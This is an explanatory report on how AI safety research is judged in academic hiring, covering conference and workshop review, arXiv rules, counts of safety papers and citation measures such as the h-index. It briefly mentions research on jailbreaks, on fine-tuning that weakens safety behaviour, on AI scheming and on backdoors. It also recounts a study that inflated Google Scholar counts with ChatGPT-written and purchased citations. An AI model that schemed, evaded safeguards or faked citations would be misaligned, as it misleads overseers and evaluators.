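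FAccT's acceptance rate rose from 24.1% in 2024 to 26.8% in 2025 (FAccT, 2025) and 33% in 2026. The latest rise coincided with a change in the review process. The conference accepted 109 papers in the first round and invited revisions of another 304, allowing about three and a half weeks for the changes. Reviewers then read the revised versions, and 216 of those papers were accepted (FAccT, 2026). The first-round acceptances alone would have made the rate 11%, though some of the other papers would surely have been accepted under the old process too. A committee that uses acceptance rates to judge quality would conclude that FAccT had become easier to get into, even though many of its papers were now reviewed twice.

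AIES has grown even faster. *The Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (2025) shows that AIES submissions rose only slightly from 220 in 2019 to 237 in 2023, then more than tripled to 748 in 2025. The programme committee grew from 139 to 690 people between 2023 and 2025, so most of the 2025 reviewers had not served in 2023. The conference chairs called the 2025 selection the most competitive to date, although the acceptance rate was slightly lower in 2023, at 29%.

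Much AIES work is about governance and ethics, but the 2025 programme also included an audit of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that produce health misinformation. TUM's *The ii group has two papers accepted at the 9th AAAI/ACM Conference* describes a more technical example from the 2026 meeting. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of people breaking social norms and tested whether this shifted them away from their usual safety behaviour. AAAI's *Archives* holds the conference's recent proceedings, which AAAI Press publishes.

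TMLR accepts submissions all year. Its reviewers consider whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would find the paper interesting, rather than whether the result is important enough for a top conference. TMLR authors can sometimes also present their work at NeurIPS, where this year's journal track has 88 papers, 64 of them from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026). These remain journal papers, so if the example researcher's TMLR paper were among them, it would get a poster at NeurIPS but presumably no credit from a list that counts NeurIPS papers.

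AAAI has had a special track on alignment since its 2025 meeting and publishes the track's papers in its proceedings, though on a strict reading of ICORE's rules those papers would not share the main track's grade. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, too late for the conference to have met the three times that ICORE required for its 2026 list.

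### Position papers and the arXiv rule

Some safety papers argue for a view or survey earlier work instead of reporting a new result. For a long time, such papers were hard to publish at machine learning conferences, but ICML and NeurIPS now have tracks for position papers. SODA Lab's *Paper Alert* (2026) reports that Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won an Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML 2026. Their paper argues that methods for keeping models from producing harmful output could also help censors.

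It is less clear how much a position paper counts. The Munich machine learning research centre MCML lists Ball and Hackemann's paper with its members' main-track papers (MCML, 2026). A stricter reader could treat the position track as separate and give the paper less weight than a research paper at the same conference.

A position paper accepted only at a workshop also generally can't be posted on arXiv, the free online archive where most machine learning researchers post preprints. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would now accept review articles and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them, and that workshop review would generally not be enough. Generative AI had made such papers quick to write, and arXiv's moderators were receiving large numbers of them, many little more than annotated bibliographies.

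The rule does not apply to papers that report new research, so most technical safety work can still go online before review. But someone who presents a position paper at a workshop can usually no longer post it on arXiv, where researchers outside the field would be most likely to find it. The author can get the paper accepted at a conference or journal before posting it there, or put it on a personal website or a forum such as LessWrong instead. The rule could therefore lead some researchers to submit conceptual safety work for peer review and others to publish it on sites that have none.

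### What happens to a workshop paper

A workshop paper typically goes through these steps:

1. The authors send a paper, often a short one, to a workshop. The organisers recruit reviewers, who may write only brief comments.
2. If the workshop accepts it, the authors present a poster or a talk. The organisers usually put the paper on a website but do not publish proceedings.
3. The authors post the paper as a preprint, and other researchers begin to discuss and cite it.
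4. The authors use the comments to write a fuller version and submit it to a main track or a journal. Conferences generally refuse work that has already been published, but a non-archival workshop paper does not normally count as published.
5. If the fuller version gets in, the authors have two papers based on the same work. Citation databases may combine the two or divide the citations between them.

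A researcher who lists a workshop paper on a CV may be preparing a fuller version, may have already published one that appears elsewhere on the CV, or may have taken the work no further. Authors tend to change titles between versions, so the titles often don't show whether two entries describe the same work. An evaluator who counts every entry could credit the same work twice, while one who ignores workshops could miss work that exists in no other form. Candidates can prevent both mistakes by listing workshop papers separately and noting which ones have a later version.

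Some conferences also offer a non-archival option for papers that go through full review. FAccT (2026) has one for researchers in fields such as law and social science, who may need to publish the work in a journal later. Authors choose an option when they register the paper and cannot change it afterward. The conference applies the same standards to both options and does not tell reviewers which one the authors chose. FAccT's *Non-Archival Papers* limits the proceedings entry for a non-archival paper to its title, authors and abstract.

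A non-archival paper at FAccT has thus passed the same review as every other paper there, and most workshop papers receive far less scrutiny. Safety researchers use the non-archival option at other conferences too. *Accepted Papers* from EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms, lists as non-archival a paper on the effects of weak AI safety regulation and another on aligning models with people whose preferences differ. An evaluator who discounts everything labelled "non-archival" would group these papers with two-page workshop abstracts.

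### How NeurIPS chooses its workshops

NeurIPS received 477 workshop proposals for 2026, of which 454 were valid, and accepted 102, or 22% of the valid proposals (NeurIPS, 2026). This acceptance rate does not apply to workshop papers, because the conference chooses the workshops before most of the papers have been submitted.

At least two reviewers read each proposal and consider the topic, the organisers, the planned speakers, the diversity of the people involved and the logistics. The conference then tries to balance research areas, applications and theory. This year's meeting takes place in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and acceptance rates ranged from 21.5% to 25.4% across the three sites, partly because each had a different amount of space.

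NeurIPS then leaves most workshops to run their own calls for papers. It announced the list of workshops on 10 August and suggested 29 August as a submission date, so many authors had less than three weeks to respond to a new workshop. If one workshop accepts 60 of 80 papers and another has room for only 20 of 80, their acceptance rates are 75% and 25%, even though both workshops passed the same selection by NeurIPS. A CV that gives 22% as the acceptance rate for a paper at either workshop is misleading.

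The workshops' topics are a better reason to look at the list. The 2026 workshops include ones on the safety and security of AI agents, verifying agents, the foundations of language model security, and making interpretability more rigorous. A safety researcher can expect more informed readers at one of these than at a random session of the main conference. A specialist may also learn something about a paper from the workshop's reputation, but a committee that relies on venue names lacks such a specialist.

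### Expert reviewers or outside scrutiny

Specialist venues appeal to researchers mainly because their reviewers know the subject and they publish quickly. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they cannot "be standing around writing". Forum discussion is faster still, and the Transformer article credits LessWrong with detailed, good-faith exchanges that traditional venues rarely offer. Conference review also has serious faults. Some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews, often enough that ICML has condemned the practice in its publication ethics.

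Slow review is a weaker objection to some of these conferences than to others. AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) lists a submission deadline of 21 May and a decision date of 16 July, eight weeks later. This is shorter than the three months that Marius Hobbhahn gave as the minimum for a conference, though the meeting is not until October. FAccT took three months to reach its final decisions. Researchers can post a preprint of a technical paper on the first day, so review need not delay readers, although it does take up the researchers' time.

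Critics worry that people who already agree with one another are checking each other's work. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, ignore mainstream conferences and then rediscover existing methods. "Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language fifty years ago. It argues that in both cases a small group of researchers with strong expectations may have read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The paper accepts that the risk of scheming is serious and calls for better evidence for it.

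Membership of the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, illustrates the problem. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in, because applicants need the trust of existing members, which they can earn by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong. An expert in a neighbouring field who has found a mistake in the work would therefore have to spend time in the community before gaining full access to the forum where members discuss it. Funding is concentrated too. The foundation Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

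Most of this evidence consists of quotations and examples, and none of it compares the number of errors in forum posts, workshop papers and conference papers. The criticism fits some venues much better than others. According to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*, SaTML's programme chairs in 2026 were Konrad Rieck, who leads a group on machine learning and security in Berlin, and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University. FAccT recruits reviewers from all six of its focus areas. A safety paper at either conference has to persuade people outside the alignment community. A workshop paper may not have to, because the organisers can choose their friends and collaborators as reviewers.

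Outside reviewers don't always read carefully either. FAccT needed nearly 2,800 reviews in 2026 and had 640 reviewers, fewer than its organizers had hoped for. Its chairs admit that some reviews contained too little detail and that a few reviewers stopped responding. For a paper on a narrow technical question, two well-informed workshop reviewers could be more useful than three tired reviewers from other fields, but a hiring committee can't see which kind of review a paper received.

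Insularity can also weaken a candidate's recommendation letters, because readers such as Alex Aiken at Stanford look for an independent writer. Fewer people qualify in a field where many share offices, funders and friends. A candidate who publishes at SaTML or NeurIPS is more likely to be known to a security or machine learning professor without those ties.

### How much weight workshop papers carry

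Workshop papers usually count for much less than archival ones in hiring and tenure, as Welsh's advice and the venue lists suggest. Colorado Springs is an exception because a paper's citations also count under its rule.

Research institutions often report workshop papers separately. MCML announced 88 papers at ICML 2026, 72 in the main track and 16 in workshops. MCML (2026) did the same for ICLR, with 33 main-track and 7 workshop papers. Workshop papers made up about 18% of the total in both cases. The centre evidently considers workshop papers worth announcing but expects readers to want them distinguished from main-track papers. These are publicity pages and do not show how the centre hires or promotes staff.

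A low average value is reasonable. Papers 9 and 10 in the example dossier have five citations between them, and a committee would lose little by skipping them. Paper 8 has 310, more than two and a half times as many as the researcher's NeurIPS paper. The dossier contains no archival version of paper 8, so it is not a duplicate, and with that many citations it is probably not a recent draft. The authors most likely presented the work, saw other researchers take it up, and moved on.

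If the same four authors had instead written a fuller version and ICML had accepted it, the researcher's CSRankings score would rise from 0.575 to 0.825, an increase of 43%. The new version would be rated A* by ICORE, A by the CCF and presumably A1 by the latest Qualis list to include ICML. Publishing in TMLR would have made the paper archival but earned no credit under CSRankings or ICORE, even though the central result could be identical in all three cases.

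The fuller version might be better. Main-track reviewers might have demanded more experiments or found a mistake, and 310 citations do not prove the paper has none. Some of the citing papers may criticise the result, and others may use a dataset from the paper without relying on its conclusions. The citations do show that many researchers found the paper worth mentioning, which is a good reason for the committee to read it.

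The committee would learn much more from a letter by an independent expert who has read the paper and checked how others used it than from the word "workshop" or the number 310. The researcher can make such a letter more likely. At Oregon State, for example, the candidate chooses three papers for the letter writers, and paper 8 could presumably be one of them.

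## How many safety papers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept a lot of safety research, although some kinds are almost absent. This matters because most of the venue lists count only the example researcher's three papers at these conferences, so safety researchers would be at a clear disadvantage if they rarely got papers accepted there.

### A count of accepted papers

The most direct evidence is the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset introduced in a LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper from its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned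 each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

The model labelled 2,328 papers as safety research, or 4.2% of the total:

| Year | Labelled as safety | Share of total | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
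| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Leaving out NeurIPS probably barely changes the share of safety papers for 2026, because the three conferences have similar shares, but it lowers the number. NeurIPS's main track accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If it accepts as many in 2026 and 8.3% are about safety, it will add about 440 safety papers to the 2026 total.

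Some of the growth may come from changes in how authors describe their work, though this could hardly explain a 25-fold rise in share. The classifier uses only titles and abstracts, so a robustness paper that mentions AI safety in its abstract is more likely to count than a similar paper that does not. These conferences are open to safety research, so for the field as a whole, the premise that safety papers miss the venues evaluators count is wrong in at least that sense.

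However, the tracker measures what share of the papers at these conferences is safety research, so it doesn't show how much safety research appears elsewhere. Its creators acknowledge that much of the field consists of workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Of the ten papers in the example dossier, the dataset could include only papers 1 to 3. A thousand researchers with the same record would make safety look well established at the main conferences, even though seven in ten of their papers had appeared elsewhere.

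### Which subfields appear

The safety papers are very unevenly divided among the subfields:

| Subfield | Papers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | What happens inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | Training models to behave as intended |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Resisting inputs designed to cause failures |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attacking models to find their weaknesses |
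| Safeguards | 199 | Filters and other defences around a model |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Testing for abilities that could cause serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watching what a model does while it is in use |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Risks from AI systems interacting |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Models that hide their goals or mislead people |
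| Agent foundations | 27 | Mathematical theory of goal-directed agents |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Rules and institutions for AI |
| Control | 9 | Getting useful work from a model that may resist safety measures |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | How AI may develop and how to respond |
| Model organisms | 5 | Models given a harmful trait so that researchers can study it |
| Biorisk | 3 | Biological dangers from AI |
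| AI welfare | 2 | Whether AI systems have interests that matter |

Interpretability and alignment training account for 48% of the papers. Scheming, agent foundations and model organisms together account for less than 3%, although they are close to the concerns about misalignment that motivate many people in the field. There are hundreds of main-track papers on interpretability but only five on model organisms, so the premise may well hold for model organisms.

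A conference may accept few papers on a topic because researchers write few, because they don't submit the ones they write, or because the conference rejects them. Five accepted papers could come from 20 submissions with a 25% acceptance rate or from 100 submissions with a 5% rate. Reviewers would be the main obstacle only in the second case.

A shortage of papers does not fully explain the low count, at least for control. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a review of safety research in 2025, lists 22 papers on control, more than twice as many as the tracker found in eight years of proceedings. Some of their authors may have been content with a preprint, and some papers may still reach a conference. The classifier may also have put similar work under monitoring, since it assigns each paper only one subfield.

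### How reliable the labels are

Any such count depends on the definition of safety. ETO, a group that tracks trends in AI research, explains in *How we define AI safety tools* that it had to write its own definition because the field had no widely accepted one. The count depends most on whether interpretability is included. Excluding it lowers the tracker's total from 2,328 papers to 1,671, which is 3.0% of all accepted papers. A reader who thinks that much interpretability research is ordinary science about neural networks would prefer a figure in between.

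The tracker's creators publish their rubric and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so anyone can dispute a label. They revised the prompt until the results seemed fair by their own criteria, but they don't report how often human readers agreed with the model's labels.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of whether safety research addresses racism, provides a partial check on the tracker's figures. It classified 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% in the tracker. The subfields that were rare in the tracker were also rare in this study, with 14 papers on scheming and deception, three on model organisms and two on control. But both projects used DeepSeek models and similar categories, so they may share some mistakes.

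Silva also ran a sample through Gemma, a model from another family, and measured agreement between the models with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was high on which papers to keep as safety or ethics research (κ = 0.89), but lower on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count (κ = 0.46). The second judgement removed 990 of the 3,172 papers initially labelled as safety.

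One author then checked the 131 cases where the models disagreed and agreed with the original label in 96. Nobody checked the cases where both models agreed, so errors the models shared would have gone unnoticed. The broad trend seems reliable, but a subfield with five papers could easily have had ten under a slightly different rubric.

In the same data, 97.1% of safety papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences, and only 63 appeared at the ethics conferences FAccT, AIES and EAAMO. That number is low because the ethics conferences are small. Safety made up 3.7% of their papers, compared with 3.1% at the other conferences. The study did not cover SaTML or workshops.

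### Whether reviewers reject safety papers more often

A large number of accepted papers does not rule out a high rejection rate. The share of safety papers among those a conference accepts is

share of submissions × (acceptance rate for safety ÷ overall acceptance rate)

The tracker's figures are consistent with safety papers being accepted at the same rate as other papers or at a lower rate. Suppose a conference accepts 28.5% of its submissions and 8.3% of the accepted papers are about safety. The acceptance rate for safety papers would be 28.5% if they made up 8.3% of submissions, but about 20% if they made up 12%.

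ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so someone could answer the question for ICLR by running the tracker's classifier on them. This would be harder for NeurIPS, where *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found the public sample too selective to use.

The conferences' own subject labels are a poor substitute for a classifier. The ICLR call for papers groups safety with fairness and privacy and lists interpretability separately, so papers in the largest safety subfield can fall outside the safety label. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing (2025)* counts 535 papers under the combined heading at ICLR 2024, but an unknown number were about fairness or privacy. ICML's safety label is narrower but still unreliable. At the 2026 meeting, it was applied to a paper on detecting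 AI-generated images, while a paper on aligning language models with conflicting goals was filed under language models, even though "AI Safety" was one of its keywords.

The best available data on submissions come from Xu and colleagues, who studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026. Acceptance rates by topic ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a method for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. The societal and fairness label used in 2024 was among the three most disadvantaged, though Xu and colleagues caution that unclear definitions may be partly responsible.

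Acceptance rates differed by topic even among papers with the same average reviewer score. In 2026, the typical gap between two topics was about 6 percentage points among papers that scored about 5. This does not prove bias, because reviewers in different areas may use the scale differently and the area chairs who recommend decisions may know things that the scores leave out. Still, a safety paper's chances of acceptance can depend on which community reviews it.

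Ten new, fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 32.5% in 2026, compared with 24.6% for ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. Currently fashionable safety topics might benefit in the same way, but papers on the closest topic on the list, reducing false statements by language models, were accepted at almost exactly the average rate that year.

Security papers may be accepted less often. BestHub's *Why Do Papers with a '?' in the Title*, a summary of an ICLR keyword analysis, gives 2026 acceptance rates of 16.3% for "security" and 13.5% for "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. These figures are second-hand, and the keywords also cover work that few people would call AI safety. If the figures are right, researchers who study attacks on models have a good reason to prefer SaTML or a security conference, but they lose credit under the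 venue lists if they choose SaTML.

### Who writes the papers

Most main-track safety papers have no known tie to the organisations usually associated with AI safety. The tracker's creators searched the full text of about 2,300 papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. They found ties in about 600 papers. The share with a tie fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The creators estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure by about two percentage points.

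Among the tracked organisations, MATS, a research training programme, led 48 papers, the Montreal institute Mila led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. Mila's figure is probably a little high, because the classifier too readily credited non-corporate institutions with leading a paper. Companies collaborated on papers more often than they led them. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. In total, 120 papers acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

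The growth in safety papers therefore comes mainly from outside the dedicated safety community. Many of these authors are presumably machine learning researchers who already knew how to write for NeurIPS and have taken up safety topics. Their success is weak evidence of how someone from the safety community would fare with a paper on control or agent foundations. It could also hurt that person's chances of being hired, because departments hiring in AI safety can now choose among candidates with conventional publication records.

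### ICLR's limits on submissions

ICLR has limited how many papers people can submit to its 2027 meeting. Nobody may be an author of more than 20 papers, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. Under a second, much tighter limit, each author may submit only one paper on which none of the authors qualifies as a reviewer, and the conference rejects any excess papers at random without review.

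To qualify, a person needs at least one paper at a venue listed in the ICLR author guidelines. The list includes the main machine learning, vision, language and robotics conferences and a few journals, including TMLR. It does not include SaTML, FAccT, AIES or COLM. The example researcher qualifies through any one of papers 1, 2, 3 and 7. Someone with only the two SaTML papers, the FAccT paper and the three workshop papers would count as a new author, despite having three peer-reviewed archival papers.

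Under the previous year's rules, ICLR recognised fewer venues but set no limit on papers without a qualified author, and excused them from providing a reviewer. Explaining the change, the programme chairs report that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the programme committee. A quarter of these were rejected without full review, and the rest were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The chairs concede that the limit may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers who have published outside the listed venues, and junior researchers with several good papers to resubmit.

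Both descriptions fit some safety researchers. A philosopher or security specialist moving into AI safety may have no listed publication, and the same may be true of everyone in a small group that has so far posted its work on LessWrong. Such a group could submit more papers by adding a qualified co-author to each. The chairs worry that this will encourage people to add co-authors who did none of the work. An extra author also reduces the others' credit under CSRankings.

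The limit probably matters less for people seeking faculty jobs, since most doctoral students in machine learning have a supervisor who qualifies. Any effect will not be visible until ICLR announces its decisions on 16 December 2026. Other conferences are trying similar rules. AISTATS allows three submissions in 2027 from authors who have never had a paper accepted at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS or AISTATS itself, so a TMLR paper would not lift the limit there.

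## The h-index and citation velocity

Citation measures do not depend on a list of venues, so they could give paper 8 the credit it lacks under CSRankings, ICORE and the CCF list. Total citations do so, but the h-index, the best known of these measures, gives it hardly any.

### What the h-index rewards

Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed the h-index in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005). He wanted a single number that would help universities and funders compare people for jobs, promotions and grants.

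The ten papers in the example dossier have 310, 120, 64, 41, 22, 15, 9, 7, 4 and 1 citations. The h-index is 7 because the top seven papers have at least seven citations each, but the eighth has fewer than eight.

| Measure | All ten papers | Without paper 8 | Without any workshop papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 593 | 283 | 278 |
| Citations per year, over five years | 118.6 | 56.6 | 55.6 |
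| h-index | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Removing the workshop papers cuts citations per year by more than half but leaves the h-index unchanged. A paper counts towards h once it has h citations, and further citations to it add nothing unless h rises. Paper 8, with 310 citations, therefore adds no more to the h-index than the second SaTML paper, which has nine.

Hirsch intended the h-index to limit the influence of a few big hits, which he worried could inflate a researcher's total citation count, especially if the hits had many co-authors and the rest of the record was ordinary. In physics, he found that the total was usually three to five times h². For the example dossier it is 12.1 times h², or 5.7 times without the workshop papers. But he conceded that the index does not fully reflect the accomplishments of someone with a fairly low h and a few seminal papers with extraordinarily high citation counts.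 The example researcher could be such a case.

### Why it grows with age and output

Like a conference's h5-index, an author's h-index cannot exceed the number of papers. It also never falls, and it can even rise for years after someone stops publishing. Hirsch used a simple model to explain its growth. If a researcher publishes p papers a year, and each receives c citations every year, then after n years

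h ≈ n × cp / (c + p)

Suppose a researcher publishes two papers a year, and each paper receives ten citations a year. After six years, their h-index is about 10. If each paper received twice as many citations, it would be about 11. If the researcher instead published twice as many papers, each still receiving ten citations a year, it would be about 17. The h-index therefore favours a steady stream of moderately successful papers over a small number of very influential ones.

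To compare people of different ages, Hirsch divided h by the number of years since their first paper. He considered a result of about 1 typical of a successful physicist and 2 typical of an outstanding one. The example researcher scores 7/5 = 1.4. Hirsch also suggested, "with large error bars", that an h-index of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university. The example researcher could not raise their h-index above 10 without writing more papers.

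These benchmarks come from physicists in 2005, so a computer science department has little reason to adopt them. Hirsch warned against relying on one number for a decision as important as tenure, and said that people outside the mainstream of a field would not reach the very high h-indices of those working on its most popular topics.

### Citation velocity

Citation velocity is the rate at which a paper or author gains citations, but providers calculate it in different ways. The simplest version divides an author's total citations by their academic age. Rosenberg Lab's *citations per year* counts both the current year and the year of the first paper, so someone who first published in 2022 has an academic age of five in 2026. If the example researcher had also published a minor paper in 2021, the rate would fall from 118.6 to about 99.

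*Non-cumulative measures of researcher citation impact* (2021) describes another version, which sums each paper's average citations per year. A one-year-old paper with 20 citations adds 20 to the total, while a five-year-old paper with 20 citations adds 4.

Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, bases citation velocity on recent citations instead of those from a whole career. When it introduced the measure for authors in 2016, it averaged the citations to their papers over recent years and left out self-citations, according to *Communications of the ACM*. By July 2023, Semantic Scholar's *Frequently Asked Questions* defined a paper's velocity as a weighted average of its citations over the last three years, or fewer years for a newer paper.

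Suppose paper 8 came out in the first year of the example record and received 40, 100, 90, 50 and 30 citations in successive years. Paper 1 came out in the third year and received 20, 45 and 55. Without the weights, paper 8's velocity is 57 and paper 1's is 40. If paper 8 receives 20 citations the following year and paper 1 receives 60, their velocities become 33 and 53. Paper 1 then has the higher velocity, although paper 8 still has more total citations, 330 to 180.

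Citation velocity is useful for finding work that researchers are currently discussing, and it lets younger researchers compete with people who have had decades to collect citations. It also favours topics on which many people publish quickly. The AI Safety Research Tracker found 657 interpretability papers at the main machine learning conferences and 27 on agent foundations. If one in ten papers on each topic cited one early result on that topic, the interpretability result would have about 66 citations and the agent foundations result about three.

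### Does the h-index identify good researchers?

Hirsch offered some evidence for the h-index by reporting that physicists who had won a Nobel Prize in the previous 20 years had an average h-index of 41, and that 84% of them had at least 30. But he did not compare them with similar physicists who had not won, so we cannot tell from these figures how well a high h-index predicts who will win.

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, ran a much larger test. They collected Scopus and Google Scholar records for 1,000 of the most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics). They then ranked the researchers by several citation measures and compared each ranking with one based on scientific awards, including the Turing Award and membership of national academies. They measured agreement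 with Kendall's τ, which Keselman also used for university rankings.

They also tested h-frac, a version of the h-index that first divides each paper's citations by its number of authors. These are the results for 2019:

| Measure | Computer science, Scopus | Computer science, Google Scholar | Average of all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-index | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Total citations | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
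| Citations per paper | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| h-frac | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The h-index became less informative over time. Its average correlation with awards was 0.27 in 1989. In the Scopus data for physics, the correlation fell from about 0.34 in 2010 to zero in 2019, as members of huge collaborations began to dominate the list of highly cited physicists. The average correlation fell even when Koltun and Hafner excluded people who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper. The correlation for h-frac stayed much steadier.

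In computer science, the h-index correlated with awards somewhat better than total citations did, and h-frac improved on it only slightly. None of the correlations is strong, partly because everyone in the sample was already among the most cited people in the field, which leaves less variation for any measure to explain. Awards are also an imperfect test, since the people who give them may look at citations. The study is even less informative about candidates for assistant professor, most of whom have neither major awards nor many years of citations.

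The example researcher's h-frac is 5, and it falls to 4 without the workshop papers. Losing paper 8 lowers h-frac by only one point and does not change the h-index.

More recent research suggests that the h-index may also undervalue technical work. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (2025) found that researchers who occasionally contributed code to their papers had h-indices about 27% lower than those who never did, and those who always contributed code had h-indices about 62% lower. This is only an association, so writing code may not be the cause. It still matters for safety research, where many people build evaluations or tools for studying models.

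### Citations and the reputation of departments

Citations agree much more closely with expert opinion for whole departments. Vucetic, Chanda and colleagues (2018), in *Peer Assessment of CS Doctoral Programs Shows Strong Correlation with Faculty Citations*, compared the *US News* survey of computer science programmes with the citations of 4,728 professors at 173 universities. For each professor they recorded t10, the number of citations to their tenth most cited paper. It is easier to look up than the h-index, and the logarithms of the two have a correlation of 0.94.

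One reason for using t10 was that many professors have no Google Scholar profile, and those professors tend to have fewer citations. Among senior faculty, the median t10 was 111 for those with a profile and 44 for those without. A study that included only professors with profiles would overstate typical citation counts.

Their best single formula for predicting a department's survey score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was

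1 + 0.130 × √M + 0.218 × √C

M is the median t10 of the department's senior faculty, and C is the number of its faculty whose t10 is higher than that of 60% of the senior computer scientists in the study. A department with M = 100 and C = 9 gets about 2.95. The formula's predictions correlated with the survey at 0.93.

The agreement came mostly from well-known departments. In a similar model that averaged four formulas, the correlation was 0.91 among the 62 departments with survey scores of at least 2.7, but only 0.36 among the 57 with lower published scores. Vucetic and colleagues suggest that respondents knew too little about the less famous departments to rate them reliably.

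Reputation may influence both citations and survey scores, so the result does not show that citations measure quality. Researchers may be more likely to notice and cite work from a famous department. The survey also seems to reflect the reputation of the whole university. When Vucetic and colleagues added a university's overall *US News* score to the formula, two departments with identical citation figures could differ by as much as 0.49 points.

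Temple University's 2023 update, which covered 5,574 faculty, had a correlation of 0.91 with the newer *US News* survey. Rankings based on publications can match the survey about as well. In *An ablation study on the use of publication venue quality*, Maiti, Shi and Vucetic (2023) tested many ways of constructing such rankings. The choice of venues affected the rankings most, and the treatment of co-authors and of recent papers made less difference, but correlations with the survey stayed above 0.90 for a wide range of choices.

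A citation-based ranking could therefore rank departments much as the survey does and still treat an individual very differently. The example researcher has a t10 of 1 because paper 10 has one citation. Temple's ranking excludes assistant professors from its medians and counts them only if their t10 is at least 83. Hiring this person would not raise the department's score, no matter how many citations paper 8 received.

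### Inflated and false counts

Papers with many authors can raise an h-index with little work from each person. Suppose the example researcher had also been one of 100 authors on each of three reports with 50 citations each. The h-index would rise from 7 to 9, but the h-frac would stay at 5 because each author would get credit for only half a citation per report.

Self-citation is another problem. Hirsch argued that it affects the h-index less than it affects total citations, because extra citations to a paper far above or below the threshold make no difference. But he acknowledged that someone trying to raise their h-index would cite the papers just below the threshold. A single new citation to the example researcher's TMLR paper would raise h from 7 to 8. Another 18, spread over the four least cited papers, would raise it to 10. These 19 citations would increase the researcher's total citations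 by only 3%.

Authors can also buy citations or fabricate them. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented a researcher specializing in fake news, had ChatGPT write 20 papers under that name, and uploaded them to preprint servers. Google Scholar credited the researcher with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. It also counted citations to papers that did not exist. When one server deleted the papers, the citations from them remained.

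The team then contacted a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster" and bought 50 more citations. The citations came from five papers, four of which appeared in one special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry. A rule against self-citation would not have caught them. Twenty-six purchased citations would bring paper 9 to Colorado Springs's 30-citation threshold for a significant paper.

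Ibrahim and colleagues suggest checking how many of a researcher's citations come in bulk from the same papers. Their c²-index is the largest number n such that n papers each cite the researcher at least n times. In a random sample of 900 Google Scholar profiles, most researchers had no paper that cited them more than once. Five authors with suspicious records had values between 23 and 45. Some Nobel laureates also have high values, so a high value does not prove fraud, but bulk citations make up only a small part of the laureates' totals.

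Ten years earlier, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) had demonstrated the same weakness in *The Google Scholar Experiment* by inflating citation counts with false papers. Such fraud is probably rare among candidates for computer science jobs, though none of this research measures how common it is. A committee can catch the crudest cases by opening a few of the citing papers.

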